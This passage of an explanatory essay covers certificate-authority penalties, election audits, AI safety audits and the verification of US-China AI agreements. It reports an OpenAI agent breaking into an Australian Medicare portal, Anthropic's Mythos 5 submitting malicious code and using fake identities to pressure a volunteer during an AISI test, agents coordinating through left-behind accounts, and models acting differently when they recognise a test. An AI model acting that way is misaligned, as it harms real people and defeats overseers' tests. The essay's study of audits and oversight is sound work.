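In the Indian breach, as in DigiNotar's, nobody knew how many false certificates there were. Restricting the authority to Indian domains stopped Chrome from accepting any undiscovered certificates for Google or Yahoo, but it left people who visited Indian sites exposed to possible forgeries.

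None of these penalties suited WoSign. It had customers all over the world, so Google and Mozilla couldn't restrict it to one country's domains. For CNNIC, they had built a list of a couple of thousand existing certificates into their browsers, but WoSign had more than 100,000 unexpired certificates. Rejecting all of them would have broken many legitimate websites and perhaps taught people to ignore security warnings. Browsers also couldn't just reject certificates dated after a cutoff, because WoSign had already falsified dates.

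Without widespread public logging, nobody could verify the date on a certificate, as Ristic (2017) pointed out. Mozilla still chose a cutoff date and relied on a threat to enforce it. According to Feisty Duck, if Mozilla saw any more backdating, it would immediately reject every certificate from WoSign and StartCom, an authority WoSign had secretly bought.

Compulsory logging solved this problem. Chrome can now use a certificate's earliest log timestamp instead of the date the authority writes on it, so backdating won't work unless a log operator cooperates. In June 2024, Google (2024) announced that Chrome would use these timestamps to refuse new certificates from Entrust, a large American authority. In 2025, Google applied the same penalty to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, refusing certificates first logged after July 31.

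Websites with older certificates from these companies had until the certificates expired to find another supplier. This gradual approach works only when the existing certificates are probably genuine. DigiNotar's existing certificates included forgeries, which would have stayed in use if browsers had refused only new certificates.

### Authorities too large to remove

Symantec's size protected it from the sudden removal that destroyed DigiNotar and gave its customers more time, but Symantec still lost its place on the browsers' lists. Chrome did not reject all the certificates from Symantec's old system until October 2018, three years after Google found the first unauthorized one. By then Symantec had sold the business to another authority, DigiCert.

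This protection depends on how hard it is for customers to leave. Free certificates and automatic renewal software have made switching easier, as have shorter certificate lifetimes, since customers soon have to replace their certificates anyway. In *Ballot 193* (2017), the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers set common rules, cut the maximum lifetime from 39 months to 825 days. The maximum was down to 398 days by April 2025, when the CA/Browser Forum (2025) voted to reduce it in stages to 47. Helme lists the stages as 200 days from March 15, 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. Hicks confirms that the 200-day limit is in force.

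Suppose an authority has a million certificates, evenly spread through their lifetimes, and browser makers give its customers 30 days to leave. If certificates last 398 days, only about 75,000 would expire within the month, so customers would have to replace the other 925,000 early. If they last 47 days, about 638,000 would expire anyway, leaving 362,000 to replace early. Removing a large authority would still be disruptive, but a threat by browser makers to do it would be more believable.

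But short lifetimes also mean that if a large authority suddenly had to stop issuing certificates, its customers would have weeks instead of months to find another authority. Those without automatic renewal would probably struggle most.

### What the logs did in 2026

Google's Chrome policy required authorities to log every website certificate by June 15, 2026, according to Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026*. Before then, authorities could issue unlogged certificates, but browsers would show a warning. Two incidents that autumn tested what the logs could do.

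The first involved eMudhra, an Indian company. MK's *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system* describes it as one of roughly a hundred authorities that every major browser trusted. On October 17, a researcher reported that eMudhra had generated the secret keys for eight of its intermediate certificates with almost no randomness. Anyone could work out the keys from the public certificates and use them to impersonate any website. Jackson, in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, reports that Mozilla received the warning at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59.

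According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), attackers could have exploited the flaw since April 2025. But the logs contained no entries from the eight intermediates in that period, so attackers could not have fooled Firefox, Chrome, Edge or Safari, which reject unlogged certificates. Investigators never established as much about DigiNotar. Much other software doesn't require logging, though, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against it.

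Although the logs were clean, Chrome removed one of eMudhra's two root certificates and later announced that it would accept certificates under the other only if they had a log timestamp from November 16 or earlier. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the keys already known to be weak. The logs could not resolve this concern because they only showed which certificates existed, not how carefully eMudhra had generated its other keys.

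eMudhra (2026) announced on October 22 that it was leaving the website certificate business. It had initially estimated that about 30,000 certificates would need replacing, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026). Linked reports in Mozilla's *eMudhra* incident file describe two Indian government sites that would not load. India's information technology ministry called the effects on Indian sites brief and limited, EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra's Weak Certificate Keys* (2026) reports.

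The other incident began with the companies that manage country domains. In late September, attackers took control of the address records for domains ending in .gh, .sl and .as, which belong to Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. Certificate authorities check those records to confirm that an applicant controls a site, so the attackers passed the check and got certificates for Google and other organizations. *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (Google, 2026) finds no reason to believe the authorities did anything wrong. This was a common-cause failure. All authorities relied on the same records, so better-run ones would have made the same mistake.

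CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that the news site iTnews compared the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates and counted 32 unauthorized certificates, issued between September 22 and 27. The logs had not prevented any of them, and Google learned of the hijacks only several days after the first. But it could then search the logs for other victims, block their false certificates in Chrome and warn many of the owners.

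Google may still have missed some. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google advises organizations to monitor the logs for all their domains, including ones they hardly use. A monitor can detect a new certificate, but often only the website's owner knows whether anyone there ordered it, so owners who never check the logs get much less protection from them.

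### Software independence

Election officials can't publish every vote with the voter's name, so if voting software changes a vote, the voter has no public entry to check. Certificates don't have this problem because an authority can publish each one with its owner's name.

In 2006, Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed that voting systems be software-independent, meaning that an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Such a system can still have bugs that nobody notices, but if a bug changes the winner, there must be evidence outside the software that could reveal it.

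A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in memory fails this test, because if the software records a vote for the wrong candidate, a recount will repeat the error. Hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner pass, since people can recount them without the scanner.

If officials learn that software changed the outcome but have no reliable record of the votes, they may have to hold the election again. Rivest and Wack called a system strongly software-independent if officials can both detect such a change and correct the outcome without a new election. A system that uses hand-marked paper ballots can meet this standard if officials store the ballots securely.

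Machines that print a voter's choices on paper are a harder case, because the voter has to notice any mistake. The printout, like a public log, is of little use if nobody reads it. In 2020 Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment with machines that secretly changed one choice on each printed ballot. Without prompting, only 40 percent of voters looked over the printout and only 6.6 percent told a poll worker about an error.

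### A small risk-limiting audit

Paper ballots make it possible to catch a wrong result, but only if someone examines them. Counting every ballot by hand is slow, so a risk-limiting audit usually examines a random sample, and continues to a full hand count if the sample doesn't support the reported winner strongly enough. Colorado carried out the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017.

Suppose a town has 10,000 ballots, and the machines report 6,000 votes for Adams and 4,000 for Baker. Officials draw ballots at random, returning each one before the next draw, and keep a running score that starts at 1. For each Adams ballot, they multiply the score by 0.60/0.50, or 1.2. For each Baker ballot, they multiply it by 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, as in the gas pump example. It is the probability of drawing a ballot for that candidate if the machines were right,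 divided by the probability if the race were tied. If the score reaches 20, officials confirm the result and stop.

| Ballots drawn so far | For Adams | For Baker | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 1.8 | Continue |
| 50 | 29 | 21 | 1.8 | Continue |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 7.5 | Continue |
| 150 | 90 | 60 | 20.5 | Confirm Adams |

If the first 150 ballots had split evenly, the score would have been about 0.05. Officials could keep drawing ballots, but a score that low suggests the machines were wrong, so they would probably soon switch to a full hand count, which would replace the machines' result.

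The audit requires a score of 20 because a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the race were tied, the score would behave like the gambler's money, since each draw would be equally likely to multiply it by 1.2 or by 0.8, leaving it unchanged on average. If Baker actually won, the chance of reaching 20 would be even lower. The audit therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of confirming the wrong winner, and this maximum is called its risk limit. The probability that Adams lost is not necessarily 5 percent, because it also depends on how likely an error was to begin with.

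The number of ballots officials need to sample depends mostly on the margin. A sample of about 150 would also be enough for a 60 to 40 result in a state with 5 million ballots. But a 51 to 49 result would take about 15,000 draws, so the town would do better to count all its ballots.

Someone who replaced paper ballots after the election could make the audit confirm a false result, so officials have to keep records of who held the ballots and check that the number of ballots matches the number of people who voted. The choice of which ballots to audit also has to be unpredictable, or a cheat could change only ballots that officials won't examine. Some officials roll dice in public to choose the starting number for the random selection.

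### Why the losing side may not be persuaded

After the 2020 presidential election, Georgia audited its result by counting about 5 million ballots by hand. Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump was about a quarter of a percentage point, so sampling with the method above would have taken about a million draws. The hand count confirmed that Biden had won, though it also found several thousand ballots that counties had left out, which narrowed his lead. Trump continued to say he had won Georgia.

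One difficulty is that an audit checks only one thing. Georgia's count was strong evidence that the machines had reported the right winner, but it did not check whether ineligible people had voted. It also could not show that every printed ballot matched the voter's choices, because most people who voted in person had used machines that printed their ballots for them.

Distrust of the auditors is harder to overcome. Suppose a voter is 90 percent sure that someone stole an election, and an audit with a 5 percent risk limit then confirms the result. If she trusts the auditors, her confidence that the election was stolen should fall to 31 percent. But if she thinks anyone who stole the election would have had an 80 percent chance of controlling the audit, it should fall only to 88 percent. Lowering the risk limit from 5 percent to 1 percent would make almost no difference, because her doubt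 is about the auditors.

Letting the losing side watch the draw and inspect the ballots should help more. Arizona went further in 2021, when Republicans in the state senate hired Cyber Ninjas to recount about 2.1 million ballots from Maricopa County. The company's chief executive had promoted claims that the 2020 election was fraudulent. Its hand count gave Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Trump 261 fewer. This is unusually persuasive evidence for the official count because it came from people who had expected the opposite. But the company's report also raised questions about the eligibility of some voters, and Trump and many of his supporters cited those questions as proof of fraud.

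## What outsiders rely on in AI audits

The Arizona recount was persuasive because the paper ballots still existed and the losing side could count them. Outsiders who doubt an AI company's safety claims can rarely check them this way, because the company holds most of the evidence and they usually need its permission to see more than a customer would. If one assurance proves wrong, they may not know which others to doubt.

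### Who checks the developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, test their own models and publish results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Their staff have the best access, but they work for a company that wants to sell the model. Several kinds of outsiders also run checks.

| Who checks | Usual access | Who pays | Who publishes |
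|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Whatever the company has | The developer | The developer |
| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards off | Taxpayers | The institute, the developer or both |
| Private evaluators, such as the research group METR | Usually a customer's access, though a few see unreleased models or internal documents | Varies, and sometimes the developer | The evaluator or the developer, often under a confidential contract |

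Brundage and colleagues reviewed the state of this outside checking in December 2025. Government testers in Britain and the United States had found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic had assessed each other's systems. But participation was voluntary, and developers could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether anyone published it. An evaluator who annoyed a developer risked losing access. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, so readers could not ask them what they had done.

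Most assessments described a system at one moment, and developers often changed the system later without inviting the evaluators back. Laws provided few specific safety standards to audit against. They generally required a company to have a safety policy but specified little about its contents, so an auditor might only be able to confirm that the company followed rules it had written.

People without special access have to rely on what developers publish. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, asking whether a reader could verify each one using only the information released with it. About 13 claims (21 percent) passed. The others failed mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or readers had no access to the necessary materials.

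A claim that fails this check may still be true. Suppose a developer says its model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests. Without the list of requests and the rule for counting a refusal, nobody else can repeat the test, even if the developer is honest. Chaudhury's audit was a proof of concept with a small sample, so the true share of verifiable claims could be quite different. But if one of those 61 claims turned out to be false, readers could not verify most of the others.

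### Four levels of assurance

An audit with privileged access can go further, but "audited" could mean three weeks of testing or several years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor checked and how much they took on trust. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
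|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and some internal documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems, company records, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud |
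| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion among several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

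At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor largely accepts the company's account of everything else. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model being tested is the one customers use. Auditors at these two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but they are much less likely to catch a company that is trying to deceive them.

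Levels 3 and 4 are meant to detect deception. Brundage and colleagues based level 4 partly on arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat. Level 4 would need several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers, so that one fault could not mislead them all.

The levels also specify how much of a company an audit covers. A developer may have dozens of models, including experimental versions and internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. An audit can be right about the best-known model without covering a riskier one. It can also go out of date when the company gives the same model a new tool or loosens a filter.

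Stating these limits in advance should reduce the damage from a later failure. If a level 1 audit misses a secret model, anyone who read its terms already knew it could. But financial auditors have stated the limits of their work for decades, and much of the public still expects an audit to rule out fraud.

### Why the top two levels are out of reach

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if major investment began soon, but were unsure of both dates.

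The main difficulty is proving that nothing is missing. An auditor can examine every model a company discloses and still not know whether there are others. Some of the most important actions also leave little trace. An employee could switch off a safety feature with a small change to the code, or copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) onto a USB stick and leave the building with it. Rewarding whistleblowers and accounting for how the company uses its computing hardware would both help, but neither can yet rule out a careful deception.

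Even a complete audit would soon be out of date. A company can change a system in seconds, so high assurance requires monitoring that detects such changes and prompts a new check. Auditors could work inside the company permanently, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants, or they could rely on automatic monitoring, which would need protection from tampering.

The evidence that would best reassure outsiders is often too sensitive to share with them. A rival could profit from a company's training records, and a criminal could misuse its weights. Anthropic and AISI have tried software that lets an evaluator run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Cryptographic methods could in theory prove a fact about a model without revealing anything else about it, but they still require too much computation for routine use.

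Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, and would benefit if audits became standard, which is a reason to be careful with their case for more auditing. Their admission that the best audits are not yet possible is more credible because it goes against that interest.

### The Medicare breach

A verifier fails when it clears a dangerous system or causes trouble through its own tests. If an AI system that no one cleared misbehaves, that damages trust in the developer. But news reports can make any AI incident look like a failure of oversight.

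In June 2026, an OpenAI agent misbehaved by breaking into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get private data from a health research agency. On June 19, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

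OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of agent runs. The company did not tell Australia until September 10, when it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency that runs Medicare noticed the message until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information.

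The accounts in Information Age mention no outside auditor who had cleared this agent. A level 1 audit of OpenAI's public products would probably not have covered the agent, and a favorable result for those products would still be accurate. The breach gives outsiders reason to doubt OpenAI's control over its internal agents, and the delay gives them reason to doubt that they would hear promptly about another breach. The breach is much weaker evidence about the work of independent evaluators.

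The Australian government responded by asking for more verification. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he said its direct effects were minor. His government plans a regulator that could penalize companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report security incidents quickly. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The country's main association of technology workers asked how anyone would know that the testers were competent.

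### When a test reaches real people

In July 2026 AISI was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left the agents connected to the internet to measure the most they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent acted against real people or organizations, 19 times in all.

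Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found that no harm resulted, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

AISI accepted part of the blame. Mistakes in the instructions for some runs made the task look impossible without going outside the test, although the agent also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people online. AISI had also been slow to reconsider whether internet access was still safe as models improved. The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28 only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It stopped the tests within about an hour of that alert.

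AISI publicly disclosed the failure on August 4, a week after its discovery, and said it was checking past evaluations for similar behavior and planned an independent review by METR. On October 23, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions out of 43. AISI had counted 10 such runs and attributed one to an OpenAI model, so the two counts agree.

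The incident raises serious doubts about whether AISI could contain the models it tested. AISI (2026) reports extensive work since then on security and monitoring, and Anthropic says that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. The incident is less informative about whether AISI's earlier findings were accurate, but it does cast doubt on the scores from this exercise. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so those runs did not separately measure what an agent could do alone.

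Tests built by the same contractor can share a fault. Anthropic describes four other incidents, all in cybersecurity evaluations that one partner had built. According to its instructions, Claude, Anthropic's model, was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

To find out how far the problem extended, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is useful evidence, but finding four known cases is a weak test, because a scan that missed one incident in five would still have a 41 percent chance of finding all four.

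### How a favorable review can mislead

A wrongful clearance may come to light only after the cleared system does harm. Even careful reviewers can clear a dangerous system if their access is limited. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits, in which auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust.

As with the weapons inspections in Iraq, a favorable audit result means little if the auditors would probably have missed a problem. A thorough audit and a superficial one can reach the same verdict, so a headline that gives only the verdict leaves out most of what outsiders need to know.

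A favorable verdict can also be correct for a reason that doesn't last. If reviewers judge a model safe mainly because its abilities are limited, rather than because its safeguards work, that reason weakens as models become more capable, even if the original review contained no mistakes.

Because METR stated its doubts in advance, a later disaster would damage its reputation less than if it had declared the models safe. It could damage confidence in Anthropic's report much more. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers without that access could not have reached that conclusion.

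### Evidence that the developer supplies

Several audits provide less protection than they seem to if one fault can defeat them all. Suppose three auditors each miss 20 percent of dangerous systems. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8 percent of those systems will get past all three. But if half of each auditor's misses come from a shared fault, about 10 percent will.

Evidence from the developer can introduce the same fault into several audits. Outside evaluators often depend on the developer to tell them which models exist, how it trained them and what went wrong in the past. Three independent auditors who receive the same incomplete file will probably all overlook what is missing.

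If a developer were caught giving auditors false records, outsiders would have to doubt every conclusion based on that company's records, whoever the auditor was. Tests that auditors ran themselves would be more credible, provided they had confirmed that the tested model was the one in use. Audits of other developers would not necessarily be wrong, but auditors who had accepted similar records from those companies without checking them would have to explain why the same deception could not have worked there.

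### Similar tests with similar faults

Evaluators also tend to examine the same things. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a finding that 57.3 percent of measures for responsible AI concern the model and only 3 percent concern the full system around it. The paper reviews 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model, about two thirds of which proposed a method rather than using an existing one. Its searches date from late 2024, so the review may miss recent progress.

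Many evaluations use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. A researcher can test whether a benchmark measures what it should by editing the questions. Changing the layout or wording should barely affect the scores, while changing the meaning often should. Li, Fan and Zhuang used this method on five safety benchmarks in *Auditing the Audit* (2026) and found faults in their own audit that could have produced false conclusions.

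| Fault in the audit | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Some edits never reach the model | The scores look stable because nothing changed |
| The software can't recognize some answers | It marks them wrong; in one test it could read only 44 percent |
| The scoring departs from the benchmark's own rules | A stereotyped sentence, for example, counts as the correct answer |
| The statistics ignore which edited question came from which original | The results look more uncertain than they are |
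| One measure is applied to benchmarks with different aims | A fair model scores badly for treating two groups alike |

The first fault is easy to follow in the main formula that Li and colleagues used:

selectivity = change after editing the meaning / change after editing the layout or wording

The denominator is the larger of the changes from layout and wording, and the software replaces any value below 0.01 with 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. If new meanings change the scores by 0.20 and new layouts change them by 0.25, the selectivity is 0.20/0.25, or 0.8, which suggests that the benchmark responds more to layout than to meaning. If a bug then stops the layout and wording edits from reaching the model, the denominator becomes 0.01 and the selectivity rises to 20. The bug makes a poor benchmark look excellent, and a reader who sees only the final number can't detect it.

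Li and colleagues found a similar bug. One kind of layout edit had no effect on the questions that the scoring software used for two benchmarks. An earlier check missed this because it examined a different part of the program. They also introduced a new fault while repairing an old one, and caught it only by inspecting the detailed output.

The study covered two small models with 200 questions per benchmark, so it shows that these faults can occur but not how common they are. None of its ten results could have qualified as confirmed, because two of the six required checks were not yet in place.

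If someone exposed a fault like this in widely used scoring software, every result that depended on the software would be in doubt, whichever developer or auditor had used it. Results from other tests would be unaffected. Evaluators who had kept the models' original answers could often correct the scores, whereas nobody can reanalyze an old breath sample. But if the questions never reached the model properly, evaluators would have to rerun the test, and the developer might have changed or withdrawn the model by then.

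### Models that may recognize a test

AI models sometimes show signs of recognizing that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. This makes good behavior in tests weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use. Even independent auditors could all be misled, because the fault would lie in the model they were testing.

Bad behavior is also harder to interpret when a model recognizes a simulation, since it might do things in an obvious simulation that it would not do elsewhere. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines this problem using simulated recreations of the AISI incident. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often stated that the people it was targeting were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack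 would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even if a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

If a model passed its safety tests but later caused serious harm, and investigators found that it had behaved well in testing because it recognized the tests, every favorable result about its behavior would be in doubt, including results from auditors with excellent reputations. The doubt would reasonably extend to models with similar training and to other developers' models that had passed the same kind of test. It would not extend to dangerous abilities the tests had already revealed, or to findings about the company's security or record keeping.

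## Verifying agreements between states on AI

A company that deceives its AI auditors may have to answer to its government, but in an agreement between rival states, the government itself may be cheating, with help from its intelligence services and chipmakers. Researchers have proposed several kinds of checks that could work even then, and they favor using many at once, partly so that if one fails, the others still provide evidence.

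*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes an interviewer asking JD Vance, the American vice president, whether the United States would consider pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

So far China and the United States have agreed on little that anyone could verify. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their presidents have also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military AI decisions, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Most verification proposals focus on the large data centers where companies train and run powerful models, rather than on weapons.

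### What states would have to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider only activities that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. Chips are easier to keep track of than data or algorithms, which take up almost no space. An agreement might require each state to test powerful new models for their ability to help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any serious risk before the models go into wide use. Each state would declare who owns large collections of chips and what the chips are doing. Its rival would then need to confirm four things:

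- The declared work happened as described, so a state can't train one model and report another.
- The declared work follows the agreed rules.
- The declared data centers aren't also doing a large amount of undeclared work.
- No large data centers or scattered groups of chips are missing from the declarations.

Baker and colleagues warn that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest check, because a state that wants to cheat needs only one gap. Suppose a state would catch 95 percent of false declarations but find only 30 percent of hidden data centers. A rival that wanted to cheat would build a hidden data center, and better checks on declared chips would not help detect it.

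Neither state would want to show the other its models or training data. One solution is a small, jointly guarded group of computers that runs the compliance tests. The verifying state supplies the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected state controls what information leaves them, so its rival might learn only whether a model passed or failed. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a workable scheme that combines a shared data center of this kind with specialized monitoring hardware in ordinary data centers.

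### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle cover all four checks, so they could back each other up.

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Some exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Many flaws are permanent |
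| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research and probably new hardware | Encryption can hide the data |
| Analog sensors | Meters show whether the declared work explains all the power that the chips use | Needs research | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Could start soon | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
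| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Chip features offer the most direct view. A chip with a feature called secure boot runs only approved system software, which could log every model and dataset the chip processes. But the state relying on these logs would have to trust a chip that its rival operates and may also have designed.

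Network taps and sensors are separate devices that both states can inspect, and some versions would work with existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data center's connection to the outside world for evidence of what the chips were doing. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to allow them.

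Sensors can only estimate how much work the chips have done. If the estimate could be off by 5 percent, a data center with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, enough to count as a large violation under Baker and colleagues' definition.

Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation that requires many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for the first Gemini models. If each of 200 people involved in a secret project independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. A government could choose those 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely. It will also need fewer people as AI systems do more of the work.

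Intelligence agencies can monitor another state without its permission. Countries with weaker agencies might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a reason to expose the other's violations. But each also has a reason to exaggerate, as the American accusations about yellow rain showed.

The technical layers are far from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". Shih, Song and colleagues also wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026) that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries would need more research and testing.

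### Physical access as a substitute

States may not have to wait for all this technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace it. For example, an AI chip could report its own location, but the report can be trusted only if nobody can extract the secret key the chip signs it with. Inspectors could instead visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. These inspections could start immediately, while most other methods need years of research.

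Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting 128 chips to each other with fast cables but giving the group only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

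The drawbacks of this approach are mostly political. Governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings, and might fear, as Iran says it does, that inspectors would identify targets for an attack.

### Finding undeclared chips

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden data centers will be the first part of verification to fail as AI developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

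Satellites can usually spot a data center that uses at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. One classifier identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container.

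These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried could hide even a data center with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They cite an estimate that companies have produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which public information links 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

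Scher and Thiergart would therefore concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment to produce them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. This method would not account for chips sold before the agreement began.

### What several imperfect layers miss

Like the three auditors in the previous section, three layers that each miss 20 percent of a given kind of violation would together miss only 0.8 percent if their mistakes were unrelated.

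Now suppose that 5 percent of the time, a common-cause failure defeats all three layers. The share of violations that escape is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.058

or about 5.8 percent. If someone publicly breaks one layer and makes it useless, two remain, and the share rises to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.088

| Layers in use | Violations missed with no common cause | Violations missed with a 5% common cause |
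|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Three | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Two | 4% | 8.8% |
| One | 20% | 24% |

Losing one of three layers raises the share of missed violations only from 5.8 to 8.8 percent. With all three layers in place, adding a fourth would lower the share only to 5.2 percent, while halving the risk of a common-cause failure would lower it to 3.3 percent. States would therefore gain more by reducing a shared weakness than by adding another layer that has it.

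Nobody has measured how often any of these layers would miss a violation, so the numbers only illustrate the reasoning. The layers might also strengthen each other. Baker and colleagues point out that a state would need engineers to sabotage chip security features, and any of them might become a whistleblower.

### Whether rivals would accept the arithmetic

Losing one layer would hardly affect deterrence. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, applies a rule from computer security that cheating isn't worthwhile if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. That loss would have to be at least 1.06 times the gain with three layers and 1.10 times with two.

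The relying state would also lose only a little confidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is cheating, and that the layers never raise false alarms. A clean result would lower its suspicion to about 5 percent with three layers and about 8 percent with the remaining two. A state that would have accepted 5 percent needs a particular reason to reject 8 percent.

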